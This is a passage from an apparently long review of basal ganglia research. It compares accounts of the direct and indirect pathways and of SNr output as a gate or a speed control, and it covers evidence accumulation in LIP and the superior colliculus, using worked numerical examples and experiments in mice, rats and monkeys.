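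Using light to excite the direct pathway on both sides of the brain made nine mice start walking more often, walk for longer and freeze less. Exciting the indirect pathway made eight other mice freeze more often and for much longer, start walking less often and walk more slowly. Light had no such effect in control mice that lacked the light-sensitive protein needed for stimulation. Neither kind of stimulation changed stride length, paw angle or the other features of gait that were measured, so the pathways had altered how much the mice walked without disrupting their coordination.

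The effects on basal ganglia output also matched the classic account. In anaesthetised mice, exciting the direct pathway reduced the firing of eight out of ten SNr neurons, to about 9 per cent of its previous rate on average. Exciting the indirect pathway affected only four out of eleven, but raised their firing to 162 per cent. Kravitz and colleagues then used a toxin to destroy almost all the dopamine fibres in the dorsomedial striatum, which left mice slow and prone to freezing, as in Parkinson's disease. Exciting the direct pathway restored their movement to its level before the damage. The account also predicts that dopamine affects the two pathways differently through their different receptors, but drugs that activate each receptor had no consistent effect on the neurons' firing.

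Much of the later evidence complicates the simple opposition. *Control of basal ganglia output by direct and indirect pathway projection neurons* (2013) reports that stimulating either pathway excited some SNr neurons and inhibited others. The overall result still favoured Go/No-go, since the direct pathway's success in starting movement correlated with the responses of the inhibited neurons, and the indirect pathway's success in stopping it correlated with those of the excited neurons. The location of the stimulation matters too. In *Asymmetric cortical projections to striatal direct and indirect pathways distinctly control actions*, Klug, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that exciting the indirect pathway in the dorsomedial striatum reduced walking, as Kravitz and colleagues had found. In the dorsolateral striatum, further from the midline, the reduction was not statistically significant,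 though they tested only five mice.

The direct pathway can even suppress movement. Some of its neurons send side branches to the GPe, the first stop of the indirect pathway. Dunovan and Verstynen describe experiments in which Cazorla and colleagues raised the number of D2 receptors on indirect-pathway neurons in mice. The side branches multiplied, and stimulating the direct pathway then reduced walking.

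More basically, stimulating a whole pathway is a poor test of selection. Exciting every indirect-pathway neuron at once should raise output in every channel. In the three-channel example, adding 15 to each channel would raise feeding's output from 0 to 15, and the animal would stop eating without starting anything else. This would happen whether the neurons active during feeding normally oppose feeding or oppose its rivals, so the freezing that Kravitz and colleagues saw is compatible with both possibilities.

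### Pathways that work together

If the indirect pathway simply suppressed movement, it would be most active when an animal is still. Cui, Jun and colleagues (2013), in *Concurrent Activation of Striatal Direct and Indirect Pathways During Action Initiation*, measured neural activity with an optical fibre that picked up light from a fluorescent calcium indicator in one kind of neuron. The mice could press a left or right lever and received a reward after ten presses in any combination. The experimenters recorded activity without altering it.

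Both pathways were more active while the mice were pressing levers and checking for food than during pauses, and most active just before a bout of actions. Activity also depended on the direction of movement. Neurons of both kinds in the left striatum became active before the mouse turned right, whether toward a lever or the food tray. A burst in either pathway predicted a movement to the opposite side, or a more complex movement, within half a second.

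Cui and colleagues consider these results compatible with Mink's idea that the direct pathway promotes the chosen action while the indirect pathway suppresses its competitors. This co-activation account can explain the earlier experiments. Exciting the whole indirect pathway would suppress the chosen action along with its competitors, so the animal would slow down or freeze. Destroying the pathway would release unwanted movements, which fits the overactivity other researchers have seen after such damage.

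But the recordings do not show that the indirect pathway suppresses competitors, because the fibre collected light from many neurons at once and could not reveal which action each neuron favoured or opposed. Simultaneous activity in both pathways is also compatible with the Go/No-go model. Dunovan and Verstynen propose a contest in which an action starts once the direct pathway's support exceeds the indirect pathway's opposition by a sufficient margin. If support rises from 5 to 15 while opposition rises from 5 to 10, both pathways have become more active, but the balance has still shifted towards movement.

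Shared inputs could also produce some of the joint activity. Klug and colleagues used a modified rabies virus to make the neurons that excite one striatal cell type sensitive to light, then recorded whether nearby cells of the other type responded. Inputs to indirect-pathway neurons also reached about 73 per cent of the direct-pathway neurons they tested, while inputs to direct-pathway neurons reached only about 40 per cent of the indirect-pathway neurons. A signal that excites the indirect pathway will therefore often excite the direct pathway too, even if the two have different roles.

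### An inverted U

In the task used by Li and Jin (2023), in *Multiple dynamic interactions from basal ganglia direct and indirect pathways mediate action selection*, two levers retracted and came back after either two seconds or eight. The mouse earned sugar water by pressing the left lever after the short wait and the right lever after the long one, and only its first press counted. After 14 days of training, mice chose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. On long trials, they first waited by the left lever and crossed to the right at around four seconds, so on these trials they changed plan without any outside signal. The balance between two groups of SNr neurons closely tracked this change.

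The researchers then excited, silenced or destroyed neurons of each pathway in the central part of the dorsal striatum. Silencing or destroying direct-pathway neurons made choices worse, and exciting them strengthened the current choice, as both older accounts predict. Exciting indirect-pathway neurons made choices worse and silencing them made choices better, as Go/No-go predicts, but destroying them also made choices worse, as the co-activation account predicts.

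Li and Jin explain this with a "triple-control" model that has one direct pathway and two indirect ones. The indirect pathways interact and push basal ganglia output in opposite directions, so their combined effect depends on how active they are. As indirect pathway activity rises, selection improves and then worsens, following an inverted U. For example, if selection were best at an activity level of 4 and the pathway normally ran at 6, partly silencing it to reach 4 would improve choices. Raising activity to 8 or removing it altogether would make them worse. The circuit behaves as in the Go/No-go model at some activity levels and as in the co-activation model at others.

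The different effects of silencing and destroying neurons may have a simpler cause. Light silences neurons briefly, while destroying them is permanent and gives the rest of the brain time to readjust. A supporter of Go/No-go could argue that this readjustment made the mice do badly. The silencing result is harder for supporters of co-activation to explain, because silencing neurons that hold back competing actions should let those actions intrude, but choices improved instead. The assessment of the paper published in *eLife* describes the evidence against the older models as solid but notes that direct evidence for a second indirect pathway is lacking. In their replies to the reviewers, Li and Jin cite growing evidence for several types of indirect-pathway neurons and suggest that other connections within the basal ganglia could serve the same function.

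An inverted U can also fit many different results, because nobody knows in advance where on the curve an animal normally sits. Tecuapetla, Jin and colleagues found in *Complementary Contributions of Striatal Projection Pathways to Action Initiation and Execution* that either silencing or strongly exciting the indirect pathway made mice abandon a learned sequence of actions. That fits a curve on which the mice started near the top. Li and Jin's mice improved when the pathway was less active, so they must have started to the right of the top. Both starting points are possible, but each is inferred from the result it is meant to explain. A stricter test would silence the indirect pathway by increasing amounts in the same animals. If Li and Jin are right, choices should first improve and then get worse.

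### Stimulating neurons by the action they encode

The accounts differ most clearly on how the indirect-pathway neurons that are active during an action affect that action. None of these experiments could test this, which requires stimulating those neurons without stimulating their neighbours. The table gives the effects that each account predicts for a mouse that can push or pull a lever.

| Account | Strongly exciting the whole indirect pathway | Exciting only its "pull" neurons during a pull |
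|---|---|---|
| Go/No-go | Suppresses movement | Weakens the pull |
| Co-activation | Suppresses movement | Leaves the pull intact, or helps it by suppressing a push |
| Triple control | Impairs selection | Could help or hinder, depending on the level of activity |

In the preprint *Striatal ensembles specify and control granular forelimb actions*, Rodrigues-Vaz, Athalye and colleagues (2025) trained mice, with their heads held still, to push or pull a joystick that could not move. Sensors measured the force. The two actions use the same foreleg muscles in slightly different combinations, so a difference in neural activity between them could not simply reflect the use of different limbs.

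The researchers recorded up to about 200 neurons at a time through a thin lens in the dorsolateral striatum. They trained a decoder, a statistical model that gives each neuron a weight, to tell pushes from pulls. It predicted the action well above chance, even before the force began to rise. Direct- and indirect-pathway neurons were equally informative, whether or not the mouse was earning a reward for that action. The decoder worked as well in mutant mice with impaired plasticity in the striatum, which never learned what action earned a reward, as in their normal littermates. The neurons' activity therefore carried information about the movement itself and did not depend on learning which movement brought a reward.

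The researchers chose to stimulate the neurons whose activity most strongly indicated a push or a pull. Each group contained 4 to 11 neurons from one pathway, with an average of 6.7. A holographic beam of light could hit a whole group at once while largely sparing the surrounding neurons. When the mouse's force crossed 3 grams, the system responded within about two milliseconds and stimulated the chosen group for a tenth of a second. On some trials the group matched the action, as when pull neurons received light during a pull, and on others it did not. Many trials had no stimulation, for comparison.

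Stimulating the matching group increased the force of the action, but stimulating the other group did not. This held for both pathways, though the effect began sooner with direct-pathway neurons. If these neurons simply made movement more vigorous, stimulating either group should have increased the force. If indirect-pathway neurons opposed the action during which they are active, as Go/No-go implies, stimulating the matching group should have reduced the force.

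The co-activation account is easier to reconcile with the result. The joystick measures the difference between pushing and pulling, and the mice tense opposing muscles during both actions. If indirect-pathway neurons suppressed pushing during a pull, the joystick would therefore register a stronger pull. Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues prefer the view that these neurons promote the movement itself, possibly through connections from the GPe that bypass the usual output nuclei. Recording each muscle during stimulation would help to separate the two explanations, because the pushing muscles should relax under the first and the pulling muscles should work harder under the second. The triple-control account can also fit the result if exciting half a dozen neurons is a small enough change to stay on the rising side of the curve.

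These results are compatible with those of Kravitz and colleagues, who stimulated a different part of the striatum for much longer and excited far more neurons. The indirect pathway may suppress movement when most of its neurons in the dorsomedial striatum are active, but still support particular movements when a few in the dorsolateral striatum are active. The newer experiment is more informative about individual channels because it preserves differences between neurons that stimulating a whole pathway erases.

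The experiment is less informative about choice, because the light came on only after the mouse had started to push or pull. It therefore changed how hard the mouse worked at an action already under way. Stimulating the pull neurons before either action begins would test whether they can make a mouse pull when it would otherwise have pushed.

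## Whether basal ganglia output chooses a movement or shapes it

Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues' experiment did not show whether the neurons they stimulated help to choose a movement or only affect its force. Researchers have a similar disagreement about the next stage, the output nuclei. The output may act as a gate that determines which movement happens, or it may set the speed, timing or form of a movement that other parts of the brain have chosen.

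### The gate account

The gate account comes largely from Okihide Hikosaka and Robert Wurtz's experiments on saccades, rapid eye movements from one point to another, in monkeys. Yoshida and Hikosaka (2025), in *Contribution of glutamatergic projections to neurons in the nonhuman primate substantia nigra*, summarise how SNr neurons continuously inhibit the superior colliculus, and how a pause in their firing lets neurons there fire and start a saccade. To check that the SNr neurons they recorded projected to the superior colliculus, Yasuda and Hikosaka (2017), in *To Wait or Not to Wait*, stimulated the colliculus and looked for impulses that travelled backwards along the neurons' axons.

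Saccades are unusually simple movements. A reach needs many more muscles, each working at the right moment, and researchers who recorded output neurons during arm movements often found more increases in firing than pauses. The Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave model, in which pauses release movements, predicts this pattern. In the three-channel example, feeding starts when output in its own channel falls to 0, while output in the other two rises to 15 and 22.5, so average output rises from 10 to 12.5. With fifty channels, 49 could rise for each one that falls. Researchers therefore cannot tell whether the output is a gate by counting increases and decreases.

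### Telling a gate from a speed control

Suppose a movement centre receives an excitatory drive from the cortex and inhibition from the SNr, and that the difference sets the speed of the movement:

speed = max(0, drive − inhibition)

Suppose a movement's speed equals the drive behind it minus the inhibition from the basal ganglia. With a drive of 20 and inhibition of 30, the animal doesn't move. If inhibition falls to 10, it moves at a speed of 10, and if inhibition falls to 0, it moves at a speed of 20. The same connection can therefore both release a movement and set its speed. If the connection were a pure gate, inhibition would always be either 30 or 0, and every difference in speed would come from the drive. Dudman and Krakauer (2016), in *The basal ganglia: from motor commands to the control of vigor*, favour a graded role and describe the basal ganglia as a critical determinant of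 vigour, meaning the speed, size and frequency of movements.

If basal ganglia output only gates movement, its pause should be the same for slow and fast versions of a movement, rather than varying with speed as it should if the output controls speed. Slightly raising the output during a movement should slow it if the output controls speed, but have little effect if the output is a gate that stays open. In both accounts more output opposes movement, so neither can explain a movement that speeds up when output rises, unless the SNr neurons act on cells that are themselves inhibitory.

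### Pauses and increases in reaching mice

Falasconi, Kanodia and Arber (2025), in *Dynamic basal ganglia output signals license and suppress forelimb movements*, recorded 646 SNr neurons in 17 mice as they reached through a slit for a food pellet, grasped it, drew it back and handled it. They divided this behaviour into nine time windows. Of the neurons, 72 per cent fired less in at least one window, and 88 per cent fired more in at least one. Sixty per cent of the responsive neurons did both. One neuron, for example, fired faster while the mouse reached and slower while it handled the food.

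These changes followed individual movements rather than a fixed sequence. When a mouse reached twice within about half a second, the neurons repeated their reach-related pattern. The pauses that accompanied reaching lasted longer when the reach took longer. When a mouse drew its paw back without food, the pauses that normally accompanied food handling disappeared.

To test whether SNr firing affects movement, Falasconi and colleagues trained mice to press a lever within 1.5 seconds of a visual cue. On about half the trials, they used light to raise SNr firing after the cue. In five mice they excited SNr neurons that project to a forelimb centre in the lower brainstem, and in nine they excited excitatory nerve fibres that enter the SNr. Presses became rare while firing was high and resumed as it subsided. Among seven mice with recordings, presses were delayed longer in those whose extra firing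 lasted longer (R² = 0.89). When a mouse pressed despite the light, neurons that normally paused for a press still paused.

This is good evidence that high output holds back a press. It does not show that each neuron's increase suppresses a particular movement, because the light excited many neurons with different preferences at once. Falasconi and colleagues say that exciting chosen subgroups is not yet technically feasible, partly because the SNr is deep in the brain.

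Some of their probes also passed through midbrain areas that the SNr inhibits, and in a few cases they recorded both an SNr neuron and its target. The target fired more while the SNr neuron paused, and its response tended to be stronger on trials with a deeper pause. Across larger groups of neurons, however, activity in the SNr and in its targets began to change at statistically indistinguishable times before a reach. Critics count this against the gate account, in which the pause must come first, but the objection is fairly weak because an SNr spike inhibits its target in under two milliseconds and the comparison covered half a second in which different neurons changed at very different times. Falasconi and colleagues think that other inputs, including those from the cortex, drive the targets and that the pause only allows this drive to take effect.

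### Holding back a glance

Increases in SNr firing could be a by-product of selection elsewhere in the circuit, or they could help suppress movements. Yoshida and Hikosaka examined this in three monkeys that earned a reward by staring at a central point while objects appeared to one side. Most SNr neurons fired more when an object appeared. Some objects had made the same neurons fire less in another task, where looking at them earned a reward, so the change in firing depended on what the monkey had to do about the object rather than on the object itself.

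The researchers then injected drugs into the lateral SNr to block receptors for glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter. The monkeys looked away from the central point more often when objects appeared on the side opposite the injection. In the reward task, their saccades to that side also began sooner. Injections of salt water had neither effect. Excitation of the SNr evidently helps restrain reflexive glances. This excitation probably comes from the subthalamic nucleus, which provides the diffuse excitation in the Gurney model, but the experiment cannot confirm this because the drugs blocked the effects of glutamate from every source.

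SNr neurons also fire more when a monkey rejects an unrewarding object, and the increase is about the same whether the monkey keeps its eyes still or glances at the object first. This is hard to reconcile with a strict gate, because closing the gate should have prevented the glance. The subtraction model allows the glance if the drive is strong enough. With inhibition of 40, for example, a drive of 20 produces no movement, while a drive of 50 produces a speed of 10.

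### Speed and position

Báez-Cordero, Ortega-Romero and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Representation of Movement Parameters in Basal Ganglia Output*, looked for graded signals in rats performing two very different tasks. In one, a rat ran on a treadmill and had to wait about seven seconds before returning to the front. In the other, it held down two levers, one with each front paw. In both tasks, the firing of many SNr neurons rose or fell steadily with position or speed, though on the treadmill only about 15 per cent passed a strict statistical test for each variable.

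Among neurons related to position, a change of one spike per second corresponded to about 3.8 centimetres on the treadmill but only 0.35 centimetres in the lever task. A neuron tied to a particular muscle or joint angle would have no obvious reason to change scale between tasks. Báez-Cordero and colleagues infer that the SNr represents speed and position in a general form that can apply to different body parts. However, of the neurons related to some variable in at least one task, only 14 per cent represented the same variable in both, and 18 per cent switched to a different one.

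A correlation between firing rate and paw position is also weaker evidence against a gate than it seems. A neuron that pauses only while the paw returns will fire at different rates at different paw positions, even if it merely permits the return movement. Comparing slow and fast versions of the same movement is more informative, but the treadmill task did this only over a narrow range of belt speeds, from 27 to 33 centimetres per second.

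The intervention supports speed control more directly. In two rats, Báez-Cordero and colleagues used light to excite SNr neurons that project to the motor thalamus. In three others, they excited SNr neurons that project to the cuneiform nucleus, a midbrain area involved in walking. The main effect in both groups was slower movement. The effects were less consistent in the lever task, and only five rats were tested, but slowing without stopping is what graded inhibitory control should produce.

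### When more output speeds the hand

A preprint by Ruan and Yin (2026), *Basal ganglia output dynamically controls skilled forelimb kinematics in real time*, reports the reverse. Mice reached through a slit for a drop of water while two cameras tracked the paw at 500 frames per second. Average SNr activity rose during the reach, which is not surprising by itself. But when the researchers excited the SNr with light for four seconds, the mice reached as reliably as before and moved their paws faster. Silencing the SNr made them reach less often and more slowly, and stronger silencing had larger effects.

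Very brief pulses had similar effects. Silencing the SNr for just 12.5 milliseconds during the outward part of a reach aborted it, and the mouse then started again. Reaches were harder to disrupt once the paw was on its way back. Exciting the SNr for 12.5 milliseconds sped up the paw and bent its path, but the mouse still opened its paw, grasped and withdrew in the normal order. If these results hold up, a reach depends on continuing SNr activity and is not simply released by a pause in it.

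The table sets these results beside the other interventions.

| Study | Change to the SNr | When | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falasconi and colleagues | More firing | Before a lever press | Press delayed or missing |
| Yoshida and Hikosaka | Less excitatory input | Throughout the tasks | Earlier saccades, more unwanted glances |
| Báez-Cordero and colleagues | More firing | During running or lever movements | Mostly slower movement |
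| Ruan and Yin (preprint) | More firing | Before and during a reach | Faster movement |
| Ruan and Yin (preprint) | Less firing | Before and during a reach | Fewer, slower or aborted reaches |

Ruan and Yin recognise that their results conflict with those of Falasconi and colleagues. Timing does not explain the difference, since Ruan and Yin's four-second stimulation began before the reach and still did not delay it. The two groups may have affected different SNr neurons. SNr neurons also inhibit one another, so exciting some could silence others that matter more. To address this, Ruan and Yin used drugs to excite or inhibit genetically modified neurons more widely. Reaches were again faster with more activity and slower with less. This is a useful check on the long stimulation, but drugs act too slowly to show what happened in the SNr during a 12.5-millisecond pulse.

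In an explanation they call speculative, Ruan and Yin treat the motor command as a running total that leaks. If the total gains 10 units at every step and loses half of what it holds, it settles at 20; if it loses only a quarter, it settles at 40. Exciting the SNr might reduce the leak and so strengthen the command, while a brief pause in SNr firing might let the command drain away. This explanation has to account for Kravitz and colleagues' finding that exciting the direct pathway made mice walk more, even though it sharply reduced the firing of most SNr neurons tested. Lower SNr output therefore does not stop every kind of movement. For now, the preprint seriously challenges the gate account but does not replace it.

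### Output as adjustable weights

A mouse's substantia nigra pars reticulata (SNr) has about 12,000 neurons, and *The Computational Bottleneck of Basal Ganglia Output* (Humphries, 2025) estimates that there are between 13 and 154 target neurons for each one. If each SNr neuron could only be on or off, the nucleus would have little capacity to control so many targets.

He proposes that each output neuron inhibits a spread of targets with different strengths, and that its firing rate sets the weight of that whole pattern. In matrix form:

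f = D × a

Here a lists the firing rates of the output neurons, D contains the strengths of their connections and f is the resulting inhibition at every target. Suppose output neuron 1 inhibits targets X, Y and Z with strengths 1, 0.5 and 0, and neuron 2 inhibits them with strengths 0, 0.5 and 1. The table leaves out the minus signs.

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Inhibition at X | At Y | At Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
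| 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 30 | 60 |

Pausing neuron 1 releases X but also half-releases Y. Increasing neuron 2's firing restores full inhibition at Y while leaving X free. Because the connections overlap, pauses alone can't free one target cleanly, so increases in firing are also part of the control. In a simulation of the superior colliculus, Humphries used 40 output neurons to control a grid of 400 gaze directions. Each neuron inhibited one row or column, so pausing the neurons for one row and one column released the location where the two crossed.

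This explains how a small nucleus could control many targets, but Humphries leaves open whether it uses that control to select movements or shape them. One of his predictions can be tested with ordinary recordings. If only one pattern of output can produce a given pattern of inhibition, each SNr neuron should fire in much the same way whenever the animal repeats a movement exactly. Humphries knew of no convincing data either way. The neurons that Falasconi and colleagues recorded did fire consistently from trial to trial, but a gate that selects movements would also need reliable firing.

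Humphries also suggests exciting separate sets of SNr fibres in the thalamus. If output acts as adjustable weights, each set should push the cortex into a different state. Different effects would rule out a single stop signal but not the channel model, which also predicts them. In that model, for example, raising output in the feeding channel would stop only feeding. A stricter test would excite output neurons belonging to a movement that was not selected. In the channel model, nothing should change because their targets are already silent. With overlapping weights, the extra inhibition would also reach some targets involved in the selected movement and could alter it.

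### Urgency, and competition in the cortex

David Thura and Paul Cisek recorded from the output nuclei while monkeys weighed changing evidence for two reaches, which none of the experiments above did. In the task they used, called the tokens task, fifteen tokens jump one at a time, every 200 milliseconds, from a central circle to one of two targets, and the monkey has to guess which target will end up with the majority. It can reach for a target at any point. The remaining tokens then jump faster, so guessing early saves time but risks an error.

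Thura and Cisek reported in 2017 that while the monkeys deliberated, activity in the globus pallidus tracked their growing urgency to decide more than which target the tokens favoured. It reflected the choice mainly after they had committed to it. The internal part of the globus pallidus (GPi) is an output nucleus like the SNr, so this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the basal ganglia pick the target by comparing bids.

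*Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions* (Thura, Cabana and colleagues, 2022) later analysed 637 neurons, including 98 in the globus pallidus from the same line of work and the rest in three cortical areas. Four patterns of shared activity accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation. One corresponded to the switch from deliberation to movement, one to the evidence and then the choice, and two to aspects of urgency. Before commitment, activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex mostly followed the evidence, and pallidal activity mostly followed urgency. Activity in the premotor and primary motor cortex, which prepare and control reaches, combined the two.

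In Cisek's view, candidate actions compete within this sensorimotor cortex. The commentary *Turning decisions into actions* describes how urgency could end the competition. Early in deliberation the competition is weak, so preparations for both reaches can coexist. As urgency from the basal ganglia grows, the competition becomes winner-take-all and the cortex commits to one reach. The two-unit model of feeding and drinking behaves similarly when its inhibition gets stronger. The basal ganglia could therefore force a decision without favouring either option.

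Basal ganglia output could still change which target a monkey chooses by changing how urgently it decides, even though urgency favours neither target. Suppose three of the first five tokens go left and the other ten all go right. A monkey in a hurry commits after five tokens and reaches left, while a patient one waits and reaches right.

*The Urge to Decide and Act* (Carland, Thura and Cisek, 2019) proposes that a single urgency signal, controlled by the basal ganglia, influences both when an animal commits to a choice and how vigorously it then moves. An earlier study of two monkeys, *Context-Dependent Urgency Influences Speed–Accuracy Trade-Offs in Decision-Making and Movement Execution* (Thura, Cos and colleagues, 2014), supports such a link. The pallidal recordings are still correlational, however, and a sample of 98 neurons could miss a small group whose activity follows the evidence.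 *The basal ganglia's contributions to perceptual decision-making* (Ding and Gold, 2013) reviews evidence for the contrasting view that the basal ganglia help form perceptual decisions as well as speed them up.

### Which claims are compatible

Most of these proposals can be true at once. The cortex may choose which reach to make, while rising urgency determines when it must choose. A pause in the right SNr neurons may then permit the movement, with a deeper pause allowing a faster one, and increased firing in other neurons may keep overlapping targets inhibited. Even Li and Jin's finding that manipulating the direct and indirect pathways changed mice's choices is compatible with this, because basal ganglia output could bias a competition in the cortex.

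Researchers still disagree about whether, for a given decision, the basal ganglia compare the options or receive the result of a comparison made elsewhere. The tokens task could help to distinguish these possibilities if researchers briefly reduced the activity of GPi neurons that normally pause for a leftward reach while the monkey was still deliberating. If the output helps to select the target, the monkey should reach left more often given the same evidence. If it only conveys urgency, the monkey should decide sooner and make more mistakes in both directions. A leftward bias would show that the output can sway the choice, but researchers would still need recordings from the same neurons to show that it normally does so before the monkey commits.

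The other disagreement is about whether more SNr output hinders a reach or helps it. Resolving this requires using both groups' methods on the same mice in the same task, with electrodes in the SNr and in the brainstem areas it inhibits. The most important neurons to test are those that pause during a reach. If their pause permits the movement, exciting them mid-reach should slow or stop the paw. If the paw speeds up instead, the extra output may have silenced inhibitory cells in the brainstem, so that disinhibition still promotes the movement but through an extra step, or the gate account may be wrong about reaching. The brainstem recordings should show which explanation is correct.

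## Accumulating evidence and committing to a choice

Comparing options takes time when the evidence is noisy, and the animal has to stop at some point and choose. Neuroscientists have studied this process largely with the moving-dots task. A monkey watches a patch of dots, some of which drift together to the left or right while the rest move at random, and reports the direction by looking at a target on that side. The experimenter makes the task harder by reducing the share of dots that drift together. In one version the monkey can answer whenever it likes, so its response time roughly measures how long it deliberated.

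### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model represents the decision as a running total, x, that starts at zero. Evidence for rightward motion pushes the total up, and evidence for leftward motion pushes it down. In each short interval dt, it changes by

dx = A dt + c dW

The drift, A, is the average rate at which evidence builds up. dW is a random step with an average of zero and a variance of dt, and c sets the strength of this noise. The monkey answers "right" when x reaches +z and "left" when it reaches −z, so z is the evidence threshold. If the dots move right, A is positive and the monkey makes an error whenever x reaches −z first.

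Suppose that left and right are equally likely and the motion always has the same strength. When the total stands at x, the odds that the motion is rightward are exp(2Ax/c²) to 1. A monkey that answers on reaching +z is therefore correct with odds of exp(2Az/c²) to 1, which gives

error rate = 1/(1 + exp(2Az/c²))

When the monkey answers, the total is +z on correct trials and −z on errors, so its average is z × (1 − 2 × error rate). This equals z tanh(Az/c²), where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1. Since the total grows by an average of A per second, dividing by A gives

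mean decision time = (z/A) tanh(Az/c²)

The table applies both formulas to a hard task and an easy one, with c set to 1.

| Threshold z | Errors, hard task (A = 1) | Mean time | Errors, easy task (A = 2) | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 0.23 s | 12% | 0.19 s |
| 1 | 12% | 0.76 s | 1.8% | 0.48 s |
| 2 | 1.8% | 1.93 s | 0.03% | 1.00 s |

In the hard task, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 cuts the error rate by 15 percentage points and adds about half a second to the decision time. Doubling the threshold again cuts the error rate by only 10 points and adds more than a second. Measured response times are longer than decision times because they include the time the monkey needs to see the dots and move its eyes.

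Monkeys behave much as the model predicts. In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, Stine, Trautmann and colleagues (2023) trained two monkeys to judge motion. The monkeys made no errors when the motion was strongest and answered in under half a second on average. With the weakest motion, they were close to guessing and took more than a second. A monkey that waited for one convincing moment might show a similar pattern, so the researchers added brief pulses of weak motion at random times. Early pulses influenced choices made nearly a second later, which suggests that the monkeys were adding up evidence.

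### Ramping activity in the parietal cortex

The lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region of the parietal cortex towards the back of the brain, receives signals from motion-sensitive visual cortex and sends signals to eye-movement centres. Each LIP neuron responds to targets in a particular part of the visual field. *On the neural implementation of the speed-accuracy trade-off*, a review by Standage, Blohm and Dorris (2014), describes how these neurons behave when a monkey chooses between two targets. Neurons that respond to the target the monkey eventually chooses fire faster and faster as it deliberates, while those that respond to the other target end up much less active. The first group also reaches about the same firing rate just before each choice, as expected if its activity is the running total of evidence and the monkey stops deliberating when that total reaches a threshold.

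Averaging across trials can mislead, because if a neuron's firing jumps abruptly at a different moment on each trial, the average will still be a smooth ramp. Stine and colleagues avoided this problem by recording 54 to 203 LIP neurons at once. In each session, 9 to 34 of them responded to the same target location as neurons recorded in the superior colliculus. On single trials, the combined activity of these LIP neurons wandered up and down, as a sum of drift and noise would.

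Attempts to interfere with LIP have had mixed results. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, describe an earlier experiment in which electrical stimulation of LIP slightly biased monkeys' choices, and another in which cooling a larger part of the parietal cortex biased them strongly. But two studies that silenced LIP with muscimol, a drug that mimics an inhibitory transmitter, found a very small bias or none.

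Jeurissen and colleagues suspected that other neurons had compensated. They silenced about one and a half times as much cortex as the two muscimol studies had, in one hemisphere in each of four monkeys. Two monkeys judged moving dots and two judged which of a pair of targets had appeared first. In the first 100 trials, all four chose the target on the side opposite the silenced area less often than before. In sessions with a clear initial bias, they were correct about 60 per cent of the time when that target was the right answer and 80 to 100 per cent of the time when the other target was.

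This bias gradually faded and was almost gone by the 500th trial, although the silenced neurons had not recovered. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the initial bias also weakened from one session to the next. Two monkeys that had learned to compensate in the task still strongly preferred treats on the unaffected side when tested afterwards, so the compensation was specific to the task.

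Averaging over a whole session could easily have hidden the effect. LIP therefore contributes to these decisions, but monkeys can learn to make them with much of it silenced on one side. It is less clear whether LIP adds up the evidence. If it did, silencing it should have made the monkeys worse at telling the two answers apart. Silencing changed which target they preferred but did not consistently impair their ability to tell the answers apart. However, LIP in the other hemisphere was intact and carries evidence for both options, so silencing both sides would be a stronger test.

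### How the superior colliculus ends deliberation

One of LIP's main targets is the superior colliculus, the midbrain structure that the SNr inhibits. Averaged over many trials, activity in the colliculus looks much like activity in LIP, which suggested that both areas accumulate evidence. Stine and colleagues recorded from the two areas simultaneously and found that their activity is very different on single trials. The colliculus produced a large burst about 150 milliseconds before the eyes moved, and on about 10 per cent of trials it also produced smaller bursts that were not followed by an eye movement. A pulse of motion affected LIP for several hundred milliseconds but the colliculus only briefly, so LIP appears to retain evidence for longer.

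Bursts in the colliculus tended to coincide with sudden rises in LIP activity. The monkey usually made its choice when a rise began from a high firing rate, but tended to go on deliberating when it began from a lower one. The combination of a high rate and a sudden rise predicted the end of a decision better than either did alone, so the threshold may be more complicated than a fixed firing rate in LIP. These correlations cannot show whether LIP triggers the bursts.

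Stine and colleagues tested the colliculus directly by silencing part of it on one side with muscimol. The evidence for left and right can be modeled as two running totals, each with its own threshold, where the first to reach its threshold determines the choice. If the right colliculus applies the threshold for leftward choices, silencing it should raise that threshold. The monkey should then look left less often and take longer when it does. It should also become better at telling left from right, because it collects more evidence before answering.

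All three effects appeared. Choices towards the affected side took 0.18 seconds longer, while eye movements in a task that required no judgement slowed by only 0.05 seconds. In a fitted model, the threshold rose by 31.9 per cent, compared with 6.6 per cent after an injection of salt water. LIP activity also built up for longer, reaching 26.4 spikes per second before the choice instead of 20.6.

The improvement in judgement is the most persuasive of these results, because difficulty looking left could explain the rarer and slower leftward choices but not this improvement. The colliculus may do more than apply a threshold, however, because accounting for the bias also required a shift in the fitted model's drift. The monkeys reported every decision with their eyes, so the experiment does not show what ends deliberation when an animal responds with a hand.

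### Commitment without movement

In a task that lets monkeys answer whenever they are ready, commitment and movement happen almost together. In *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025) separated the two by making rats wait. A rat kept its nose in a central port for 1.5 seconds. During the last 0.2 to 1 second, it heard clicks from speakers on its left and right. It then earned water by turning to the side that had produced more clicks. The rat could decide well before it was allowed to move, and the researchers looked for the moment of commitment, after which further evidence no longer changes the choice.

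Researchers recorded from hundreds of neurons at a time in the frontal cortex and striatum of 12 rats, then trained an artificial network to describe how the neurons' shared activity changed from moment to moment. Two numbers were enough to describe that activity well. Early in a trial, each click pushed the activity one way or the other along a line. Later, the activity turned in a largely perpendicular direction, and clicks had little further effect on it.

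Luo and colleagues then built a simpler version of this description, based on the drift-diffusion model. A weight sets how strongly each neuron's firing depends on the running total of evidence, and this weight can change when the total reaches its threshold. If the weight stays the same, the neuron's firing ramps up and then levels off. If the weight is zero before the threshold and large after it, firing jumps at the moment of commitment. The same process can therefore produce both the ramps and the sudden steps that researchers have argued over.

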